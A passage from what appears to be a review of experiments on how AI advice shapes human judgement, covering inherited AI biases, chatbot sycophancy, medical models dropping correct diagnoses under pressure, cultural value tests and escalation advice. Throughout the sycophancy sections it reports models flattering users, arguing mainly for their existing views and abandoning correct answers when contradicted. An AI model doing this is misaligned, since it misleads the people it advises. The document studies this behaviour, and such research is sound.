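Part of this difference arose because the AI was about three times as biased as the human advisers, but participants also learned more from the same answers when they believed that a machine had produced them. When the researchers told participants that the AI's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55 per cent in the last block, instead of 61. When they presented the human answers as an AI's, participants did become more biased, and the share rose from 49 to 55 per cent.

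Glickman and Sharot describe the result as a feedback loop that amplifies human bias. This fairly describes the whole chain, from 53 per cent in the first group to 61 per cent among the later users. But practice had brought the later users to an even split before they used the AI, so each of them acquired a bias instead of having an existing one amplified. The experiment also covers only one cycle of the loop, because nobody trained a second model on the later users' answers.

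Another of their experiments comes closer to amplifying a bias that people already had. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, men and women of different races, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85 per cent of these pictures showed White men. Afterwards, they picked the White man 38 per cent of the time. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. However, everyone saw similar pictures, and the analysis did not test whether those with the strongest stereotypes changed most. Some participants may also have treated the pictures as information about who holds such jobs.

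Users can learn good judgement from a system in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points shifted their own estimates by only about two points. Relative to baseline, the two effects were about the same size, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

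### Errors that remain after the system has gone

If users learn a system's bias, switching the system off may not restore their earlier judgement. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease, so participants could have no prior beliefs about it. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and judged whether each patient was ill by which colour was more common. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for most images but was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. People working without the AI rarely got these images wrong.

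After a series of images with the AI's advice, participants continued without it. In Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the researchers repeated the procedure. (The table leaves out the groups they warned about errors, who made fewer mistakes.)

| Errors on the type of image the AI got wrong | With the AI | After its removal | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|
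| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, first experiment | 29% | 19% | not tested |
| 2026, second experiment | 24–35% | 24–31% | not tested |

In all four experiments, participants kept making many of the errors after they stopped using the AI. They also showed the bias on images that the AI had never advised on. In the second experiment of 2023, participants judged five images in which the colours were split evenly, so neither answer was correct. Former users chose the answer that matched the AI's bias for an average of 2.9 of these images, compared with 2.2 for people who had never used the AI.

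Practising without the AI first did not protect participants from its errors. In the third experiment of 2023, half of the participants first did the task unaided and got only 7 per cent of the critical images wrong, but their error rate rose to 37 per cent once they had the AI's advice. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to protect them either, since 81 per cent of all participants in that experiment said they had detected some.

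Average error rates are a poor guide to how much a particular user has absorbed the AI's bias, because people differed widely. If everyone in the second experiment had had the same 35 per cent chance of getting each critical image wrong, the standard deviation of individual error rates would have been about 15 percentage points, but it was 39. Some participants probably copied the AI on nearly every critical image, while others ignored it.

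Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI, or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. The second explanation fits the fall from 35 to 18 per cent, but it doesn't easily explain why people favoured the AI's answer for evenly split images. Both explanations could be partly right.

Users can also resist a system's advice and still learn from it, as participants seem to have done with the dengue-heavy model in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues. Records of how often users override a system would not show this influence.

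Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but in their experiments the unaided phase came straight after the assisted one. Glickman and Sharot say it is unknown how long the bias they observed would last. A bias learned in a few minutes could fade just as quickly, especially if people found out which of their answers were wrong. Vicente and Matute also cite a little evidence from real work, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which repeated exposure to a model's predictions seemed to change how a group of clinicians made decisions. A single case can't show how common or lasting such changes are.

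### Artificial advice, small stakes and online participants

The most biased systems in these experiments were artificial. The language models that Wilson and colleagues tested favoured White applicants for high-status jobs 61 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison group, rather than recommending every White applicant and rejecting all the others. The result for moderately biased advice, after which 75 per cent of shortlists had a White majority, is therefore a better guide to the effect of such models than the 90 per cent after severely biased advice. Even the smaller effect would be serious in hiring, where the same system may screen thousands of people.

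Each participant saw severely biased advice only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who saw dozens of shortlists with no Black applicants might become suspicious. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, on German and Turkish applicants, in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias. But recruiters might see a bias of 75 per cent as ordinary variation, particularly if each handled only a few vacancies.

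The stakes were also low. Wilson and colleagues paid participants $8.65 whatever they chose, and nobody gained or lost a job. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could change their own pay by only a few euros. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they could also make people more willing to defer to the system if following an approved system protects them from blame.

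Most of the other participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and some of them probably rushed. In the hiring experiment, people chose the unqualified applicant in 15 per cent of the original 2,300 decisions. The researchers excluded those decisions, but participants who passed this easy check could still have skimmed the other résumés.

Expertise may protect people less than one would hope. In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a system that makes recommendations with one that helps users test hypotheses. Participants performed equally well with both, but recommendations led them to require less evidence before reaching a judgement and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health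 emergencies, in which people without advice made unbiased decisions, but biased recommendations strongly influenced experts and non-experts alike. The reluctance of the Commission's professionals shows that experts don't always defer, but their decisions were still unfair because they also had biases of their own.

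## Experiments on assistants that adapt to the user

Most systems in the experiments so far gave every user the same advice about the same case. But a chat assistant often receives the user's opinion, or clues to the user's culture, along with the question. If the assistant is sycophantic, two benefits officers with opposite hunches about the same file may each get mostly arguments for their own view.

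Training on human approval encourages assistants to agree with their users. Developers have people compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce the kind people prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 paper in which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, called sycophancy a "general behavior of AI assistants" and attributed it partly to such preferences. Batista and Griffiths suggest other possible causes. A model may treat a request for help with a hunch as a request to support the hunch, or may continue in the direction the conversation has taken.

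Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that making an assistant more accurate can lower users' approval of it. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, this version was accurate 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model. But people who discussed policy or drafted emails with it found it less respectful and less satisfying. People did not rate versions instructed to flatter them significantly higher than the ordinary model, so making chatbots more agreeable than they already are may not raise approval further.

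### A guessing game with a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their model of sycophancy on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. They typed a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then showed them another three numbers that fitted the rule, and they guessed again. After one more set of numbers, they made their final guess.

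Most people who try this puzzle start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "each number goes up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 can't correct that guess because it fits it, while a sequence such as 18-4-30 rules it out at once. Batista and Griffiths varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
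|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing (ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the ordinary chatbot, about 94 per cent of participants ended with a wrong rule, but average confidence still rose. Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but they could tell that they hadn't worked it out. More of them also dropped out, with about 16 per cent giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those who saw sequences that fitted their guess. The dropouts can't explain the difference in success, because even if a further 16 per cent of the random group had all failed, about 25 per cent would still have found the rule.

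It is less certain that the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic. It may have shown sequences like 8-10-12 to almost everyone because they are the obvious way to continue 2-4-6. These sequences would mislead the many people who guess "goes up by two", even if the chatbot ignored their guess. Comparing the sequences it gave to people with different guesses would settle this.

The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that the ordinary chatbot was much worse than an unbiased source of examples, but not that it was worse than having no chatbot. In Wason's original puzzle, participants proposed their own sequences and learned whether they fitted the rule. In this experiment, the chatbot supplied all the evidence after the first three numbers, so someone without it would have seen only 2-4-6 and had little chance of finding the rule.

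### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include decisions made without AI, and its results point in the opposite direction. Its 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to choosing how much money to share with a stranger. After reading a task, participants said which way they leaned. They made about a third of their decisions without a chatbot, a third after talking to an ordinary one, and a third after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Each conversation lasted up to four minutes, and the suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the participant leaned.

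The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the participant's side. Yet it brought the decisions of people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Without AI, their decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth.

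The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Participants diverged to an even marginally significant degree in only one task, which asked how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 30 tasks. Moral tasks did not differ significantly from the others. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made participants slightly more accurate, which convergence does not guarantee because people can converge on a mistake.

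Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields what would happen. About 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart, and only 10 per cent expected as much convergence as the experiment produced. Conlon and Schwardmann may have encouraged the pessimistic answer by raising sycophancy first and then telling respondents to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic.

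Sycophancy still had an effect. The chatbot instructed to build confidence drew 77 per cent of its considerations from the participant's side, and almost all of the convergence disappeared. Even this chatbot did not leave people significantly further apart than they were without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models with the same opening messages. All were sycophantic, but about three quarters were less so than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy had not increased since 2024. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which fits Naveed and Fain's evidence that users don't want more flattery than they already get.

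### Discounting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect an assistant to favour their opinions and correct for this. In their model, two users with different opinions consult an AI that has some information about the best answer but shifts its advice towards each user's opinion. Users who know the size of the shift can subtract it and recover the information.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one officer puts the chance of fraud at 70 per cent, another puts it at 30, and an honest assessment of the file would be 50. The assistant shifts the estimate it gives each officer towards that officer's view. Each officer subtracts the shift they expect from the assistant's estimate, then moves their own estimate halfway to the result.

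| Actual shift | Shift the officers expect | Estimates the assistant gives | Officers' final estimates | Final gap (40 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 30 points | 30 points | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 80 and 20 | 70 and 30 | 40 |
| 10 points | none | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 30 points | none | 80 and 20 | 75 and 25 | 50 |

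If officers correctly anticipate the shift, its size doesn't matter. When the assistant is much more sycophantic than they expect, the gap between them doesn't change, which is roughly what happened with the chatbot instructed to build confidence. Only officers who take heavily slanted advice at face value move further apart.

The table also shows that convergence doesn't prove that users discount anything. When the shift is small, even officers who expect no shift end up closer together, because the advice still contains some information that contradicts them. The participants may simply have responded to the 38 per cent of considerations on the other side.

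The best evidence that users learn to discount flattery is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions. A better test would be to tell a random half of participants that the assistant tends to take their side. If users already discount its flattery correctly, the warning should have little effect.

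Other experiments suggest that many users don't notice the slant. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots had instructions to behave that way, so users may be better at correcting for the milder slant of an ordinary assistant. People might also discount praise without thinking of it as bias.

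### Why the two results differ

The chatbot could contribute more in the decision tasks than in the guessing game. It could do a calculation or mention a risk the participant had missed, even while taking their side, whereas in the game it could show only a few numbers, and a badly chosen sequence gave the participant almost no information. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts. A benefits officer might gain from a sycophantic assistant that can supply the rules on childcare payments, but less from one that only looks for examples of fraud.

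Batista and Griffiths compared an ordinary chatbot with unbiased examples, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no chatbot. Both results can be true, because a slanted adviser can be better than no adviser and still much worse than an impartial one. The first comparison is more relevant to an office choosing between a sycophantic assistant and a neutral one. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test an impartial chatbot, which might have drawn people even closer together.

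Batista and Griffiths measured whether people found the truth and how sure they felt, while Conlon and Schwardmann concentrated on choices. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured participants' confidence that their original leaning was correct, the ordinary chatbot did not detectably widen the gap between the two groups. But participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Added confidence was justified in the tasks where accuracy improved, but not in the guessing game. In tasks without a correct answer, there is no way to tell whether it was justified.

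Neither experiment tested long-held beliefs. Participants formed their guesses and leanings within minutes and had little reason to defend them. An officer who has been suspicious of migrant families for years may pay less attention than the participants did to the counterarguments that an assistant still provides.

### Political attitudes and personal conflicts

Rathje and colleagues studied beliefs that people were more likely to care about. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. In the first experiment, one chatbot was instructed to affirm the participant's view, one was instructed to question it, and one had no special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

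The affirming chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes. The experiments show that a developer could build an assistant that entrenches political opinions, but they don't show that ordinary chatbots were doing so. They measured attitudes only before and after brief conversations, and the effects of years of use could be larger or smaller.

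The third experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some chatbots presented one-sided facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for most of the participants' enjoyment. Content also mattered more than tone in other results. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, flattery predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, slanted information had a strong effect and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. Removing the compliments from an officer's assistant would therefore do little good if it still mainly listed evidence for the officer's suspicion.

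In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal disputes in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

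In the real conflicts, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an affirming one. Telling participants that a reply came from a human instead of an AI did not detectably change its effect on their judgement.

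Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap between the two groups could have arisen because endorsement made people more self-righteous, criticism made them humbler, or both. The endorsing chatbot was about as agreeable as leading commercial models, so the experiment is better evidence that a more critical assistant could help users than that consulting an ordinary one harms them.

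Naveed and Fain included an ordinary chatbot in their policy discussions. They found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, although the version that put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary one to lower their confidence. The experiment divided 200 people among four versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no group without a chatbot.

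### Medical models and a suggested diagnosis

A doctor who asks an assistant to check a diagnosis has usually told it the diagnosis first. Several 2026 studies tested how medical and general-purpose models respond when someone suggests a wrong answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had nine models read 1,391 cases and list the most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms.

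The models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's suggestion in 23 per cent of conversations overall, and in 32 per cent when the suggestion was a plausible alternative. Newer commercial models switched less often. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to plausible alternatives in 10.7 per cent of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 per cent. When the patient named a disease that doesn't exist, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8 per cent of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model, adopted it in half.

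Counting only the cases where a model adopts a suggestion understates how unstable its advice is. When given a plausible but wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of conversations, usually to one the patient had not mentioned. Some of these changes may have corrected an initial mistake. But a doctor could take the change as a sign that the challenge had merit, even though the model had received no new evidence.

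*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to professional use, because some of its simulated users were senior doctors. The researchers took 800 medical questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, then put nine models under pressure for three turns. By the end, GPT-4o had abandoned 16 per cent of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again, and 96 per cent when a simulated chief of medicine contradicted it. Such extreme deference isn't inevitable. GPT-4o is now an old model, and two of its contemporaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, kept most of their correct answers.

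A model should give some weight to a senior doctor's opinion, since real senior doctors are often right. The tests count every changed answer as a failure because the researchers knew that the original answer was correct. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly but would also ignore good corrections, so Xiao and colleagues separately tested whether models would accept valid evidence against a wrong answer.

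Users can also pass on a mistake without stating an opinion, by building it into a question. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 patients' questions from an online forum where doctors had corrected a false assumption instead of answering as asked. In one, a woman who takes insulin asks how to remove a splinter from a red, injured toe, but she needs urgent care. Models, including GPT-5, often warned about the danger but still gave instructions. Similarly, an officer who asks "Which of these invoices best supports a fraud finding?" already assumes guilt, and an assistant could answer without correcting that assumption.

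These experiments tested models, and the first two used simulated users. They can't show how often a doctor would end up with a wrong diagnosis, which also depends on what the doctor would have done with an honest answer. In the study of dermatologists by Wies and colleagues, doctors who were wrong accepted the AI's correct diagnosis only about half the time. At that rate, if a model adopted 16 out of every 100 wrong diagnoses when it would otherwise have corrected them, its sycophancy would prevent about eight corrections. Sycophancy could do further harm by making the doctor more confident and less likely to order another test.

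To measure this, researchers would need to record doctors' first diagnoses and give them to the assistant in a random half of cases. The cases would have to include enough wrong first diagnoses, and a further group of doctors should reconsider their diagnoses without AI. The experiments with doctors described earlier did not vary whether the system knew the doctor's opinion, so they can't separate the effect of a sycophantic answer from that of an ordinary wrong one.

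## Tests of the cultural assumptions in language models

A language model can lean towards one culture's values before its user has expressed any opinion, as in the earlier example of an assistant that treats cash payments to a grandmother as a warning sign. Researchers have mostly measured this by giving models questionnaires written for people.

### Measuring the distance from a country

Most tests use one of two surveys. One is the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as family, religion and authority in many countries. The other is a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which produces six scores, each running roughly from 0 to 100. These include individualism and power distance (the degree to which people accept unequal power). Researchers put the questions to a model many times, calculate its scores from the average answers, and add up how far each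 score is from a country's.

Here is an example with two invented countries and only two of the scores:

| | Individualism | Power distance | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 0 | 110 |
| Country B | 20 | 80 | 110 | 0 |
| Model, no country named | 75 | 45 | 15 + 5 = 20 | 55 + 35 = 90 |
| Model told to answer for B | 40 | 65 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 15 = 35 |

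Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, call an average difference of up to 15 points per score a strong alignment, and one of 15 to 20 points a soft alignment. By that standard, the model is strongly aligned with culture A by default and softly aligned with culture B when told to answer for B. The average can hide a large difference on a single score. If only two scores were averaged, a model that matched B's individualism exactly but differed by 30 points on power distance would still count as strongly aligned.

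The scores are also sensitive to small changes in the answers. Hofstede's formula for individualism is

individualism = 35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + C

where m04 is the average answer to question 4 on a five-point scale, and so on. If the average answer to a single question moves by half a point, the score moves by 17.5. Luther and Brown choose the constant C so that the midpoint of all the scores in their test is 50. If every model leaned equally towards individualism, this step would remove the lean from the results.

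They also changed the questions to ask what "the average person" feels instead of what the respondent feels, because models often decline to answer questions about themselves. The test therefore measures whose values a model treats as average, and these may differ from the values it would apply when giving advice.

### American answers from American and Chinese models

A 2024 audit led by Yan Tao compared GPT models' answers with national survey data. The answers resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, as Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*. Cultural prompting, which tells the model which society to answer for, brought newer models' answers closer to the values of many countries. It failed for some others or even increased the bias, according to Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell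 (2025) in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

Luther and Brown tested whether Chinese models also lean toward American cultural values. They gave Hofstede's questions on cultural values to two DeepSeek models and four GPT models in English and in Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer for the United States or China. In English with no country named, the answers of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all aligned strongly with the United States. Both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to the United States than to China in every combination of language and instruction.

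Prompting the models in Chinese instead of English reduced their total distance from China by 15 per cent. Prompting them in English but telling them to answer for China reduced it by 30 per cent. Only GPT-4.1, prompted in Chinese, aligned strongly with China.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a larger comparison, found the same pattern. It gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered both more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese or giving them a Chinese persona made only a slight difference.

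A model's answers can also match a country's by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models described different countries, their answers bunched near the middle of most scales, far from the survey results. A model that gives middling answers for every country will match any country whose survey results are near the middle. This may be why GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 aligned strongly with Iran when no country was named in Luther and Brown's next study.

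### What cultural prompting fixes and what it distorts

In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown told eight models to answer for China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Seven moved closer to the target countries overall. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most among the models that had started reasonably close to any country, cutting its total distance by 24 per cent. But Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries, and its total distance rose by more than a quarter.

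Instructing the models to answer for France increased their total distance from France by 14 per cent, and all eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. They seem to have replaced French values with a generic Western set. An average improvement across many countries can therefore hide a worse result for the country that matters to a particular user.

Cultural prompting can also produce stereotypes. Models answering for Japan rated free time as so unimportant that they scored below real Japanese respondents on indulgence. For India and China, they gave answers so high in national pride that their scores on long-term orientation moved away from the survey data. The answers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 varied most from country to country, but neither was among the three most accurate models, which suggests that they exaggerated the differences.

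Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting on a professional question, using a survey of 278,383 teachers in 55 countries and territories. The teachers had rated ten statements about the benefits and risks of AI in education on a four-point scale. The researchers gave the same statements to Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast, testing each model with more and with less reasoning. When the prompt named no country, every model overstated the benefits teachers saw, and GPT-5.2 rated the risks higher than teachers in any country did.

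Naming the country helped Gemini most. Its average error on benefits without reasoning fell from 0.82 to 0.70 points, while Claude's error with reasoning rose from 0.33 to 0.38. Gemini was best at ranking countries by how much benefit their teachers saw, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match), but its error was still the largest of the four models. A ministry could use it to guess where teachers see more benefit, but not to estimate how much they see. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it made Gemini and Grok less accurate about risks.

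Some of the error may come from timing. The teachers answered during the 2023–2024 survey cycle, and people's views of AI may have changed before the researchers tested the models.

### Wording, averages and other weak points

Khan and colleagues tested five models current in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how much the cultural values a model appears to hold depend on how a question is asked. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also compared job application letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons first significantly changed their ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.

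Leaving out a neutral option can also create a preference. An earlier study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when they forced the model to choose between countries, but when they allowed "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. A forced choice can still reveal a preference that would matter when a user demands a decision, but it doesn't show that the model would express that preference when it is free not to choose.

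Tao and colleagues got nearly the same answers when they repeated their questions or described the teachers more narrowly, though they didn't try reversing the options. Luther and Brown's figures are less stable. With the same language and no country named, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States in their first study and 97.1 in the second, enough to change its alignment from strong to soft. The second study used more responses per model and a different set of models and countries, which also affects the constants in the formulas.

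Agreement on one value does not reliably predict agreement on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six scores, then by all six. The two groupings matched at a level close to chance, both for real survey data and for the models. A test of individualism therefore can't show that a model is "Western" about religion or authority.

They also found that models told to answer for a country were further from real national opinion than countries were from one another. The average distance was about six times as large with a simple instruction and about twice as large with an automatically optimised one. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. National averages tend to be close together because each combines many people's answers, and a model that picks one option per question can't match an average that falls between two options.

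A national average isn't a culture, and it may not describe anyone in the country. If half the population thinks families should pay grandparents for childcare and half thinks grandparents should do it for free, a model that reproduced the average perfectly could still misjudge every family. When asking a model about a Dutch family whose grandparents came from Morocco, a benefits officer also has no obvious country to name. Naming Morocco might make the model less accurate about people who have lived in the Netherlands all their lives.

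### From survey answers to advice

Some researchers now study the advice models give instead of asking them about values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has to choose between a job abroad and caring for ageing parents. The prompts were in English or the local language, and some ended with a sentence such as "I am from India".

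Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with answers to the World Values Survey, rescaled to the same range. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores for eight of the ten countries.

| Country | Survey score | Score of the advice | Gap |
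|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

The gaps for Russia, China and Brazil are larger than India's, although Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as having the largest. The advice for India was the most collectivist, so the models seem to have adapted to Indian users more than to others.

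The negative gap for Japan is also weak evidence for Jeripity Venkata's interpretation that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. When the prompt was in English and named the country, the advice for Japan scored 3.5, the same as for China and Mexico, so Japan stands out mainly because its survey score is so high.

The size of the gaps means little, because the two scales are not really comparable. Some countries have survey scores of exactly 1 or 5 on a question. If the scale ran between the most extreme possible answers, as Jeripity Venkata describes it, every respondent in those countries would have had to give the same extreme answer. The scale may instead have run between the lowest and highest countries. The user's country was also available to the models that scored the advice, so their stereotypes about it could have affected the scores.

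The comparison between topics is more useful, though it rests on only ten dilemmas. Relative to the surveys, the advice was most individualist about marriage and women's careers. But when users wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, the models advised more deference than would be expected from the surveys. A single score for individualism would hide this difference. A more direct test would give the same models both survey questions and dilemmas, and check whether their survey answers predict their advice.

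Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas and had them choose from ten pre-written pieces of advice for each. Each answer represented a different cultural region, with the region's name removed. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often. On average, the models chose it 20 per cent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 31 per cent of the time. They chose the Eastern European and Middle Eastern answers about 6 per cent of the time each.

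Rahman and Salam call this a Western-centric worldview, but the models chose sub-Saharan African answers (11.5 per cent) about as often as those from English-speaking countries (11.3 per cent). Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, wrote all the answers from short descriptions of each region. Reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable, but the Nordic ones may still have sounded more sensible or tactful. Rahman and Salam didn't ask people to choose, so we don't know whether Egyptians or Poles would have preferred the Nordic answers too. They also used only English.

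*Evaluating the cultural alignment of multilingual LLMs in typical Japanese workplace scenarios* used human judges, who rated five models' answers to workplace problems in 1,718 sessions. This avoids comparing the models' advice with loosely related survey questions, but the ratings depend on who the judges are.

### Scores for job interviews

Cultural assumptions can also affect how a model judges people. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score anonymised transcripts of practice interviews with 99 Indian and 95 British or Irish-based job seekers. Both models rated the Indian group as less employable. The gap in GPT-4o's scores was still 0.44 points on a five-point scale after the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

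The Indian participants' lower ratings may not be due to cultural bias. They were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The other group also spoke English as their first language. Rao and colleagues had no ratings from human recruiters, so they can't tell whether the models underrated the Indian participants or the other group gave better answers.

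In a second, cleaner test, they put different names into 50 of the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, and had GPT-4o score them again. Caste and region had no significant effect, and the small effects of gender disappeared in follow-up comparisons. If cultural bias does explain the gap between the two groups, it probably works through how people speak, so removing their names would not fix it.

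### Advice on war and diplomacy

Governments are also considering language models for foreign-policy work. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* and varied the country asking for advice. In one scenario, a state that has rejected an old border treaty must either accept the border or send in troops.

When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. None of the seven models did so for China, India or Russia. When the models could also recommend threatening force, they were still most likely to advise the United States and Britain to escalate. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) extends the test to eight models, including one from DeepSeek. According to *Asking AI How to Respond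 to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a summary by the American think tank CSIS, all eight recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia.

It isn't clear whom this favours. The models' answers may reflect a view that Western force is more legitimate, or they may reflect how often these countries appear as military powers in the training data. Either way, an American planner who already leans towards a strike would be more likely to get support from the models than a Chinese planner who does. Jensen and colleagues did not test users, and the models they originally tested date from 2024.

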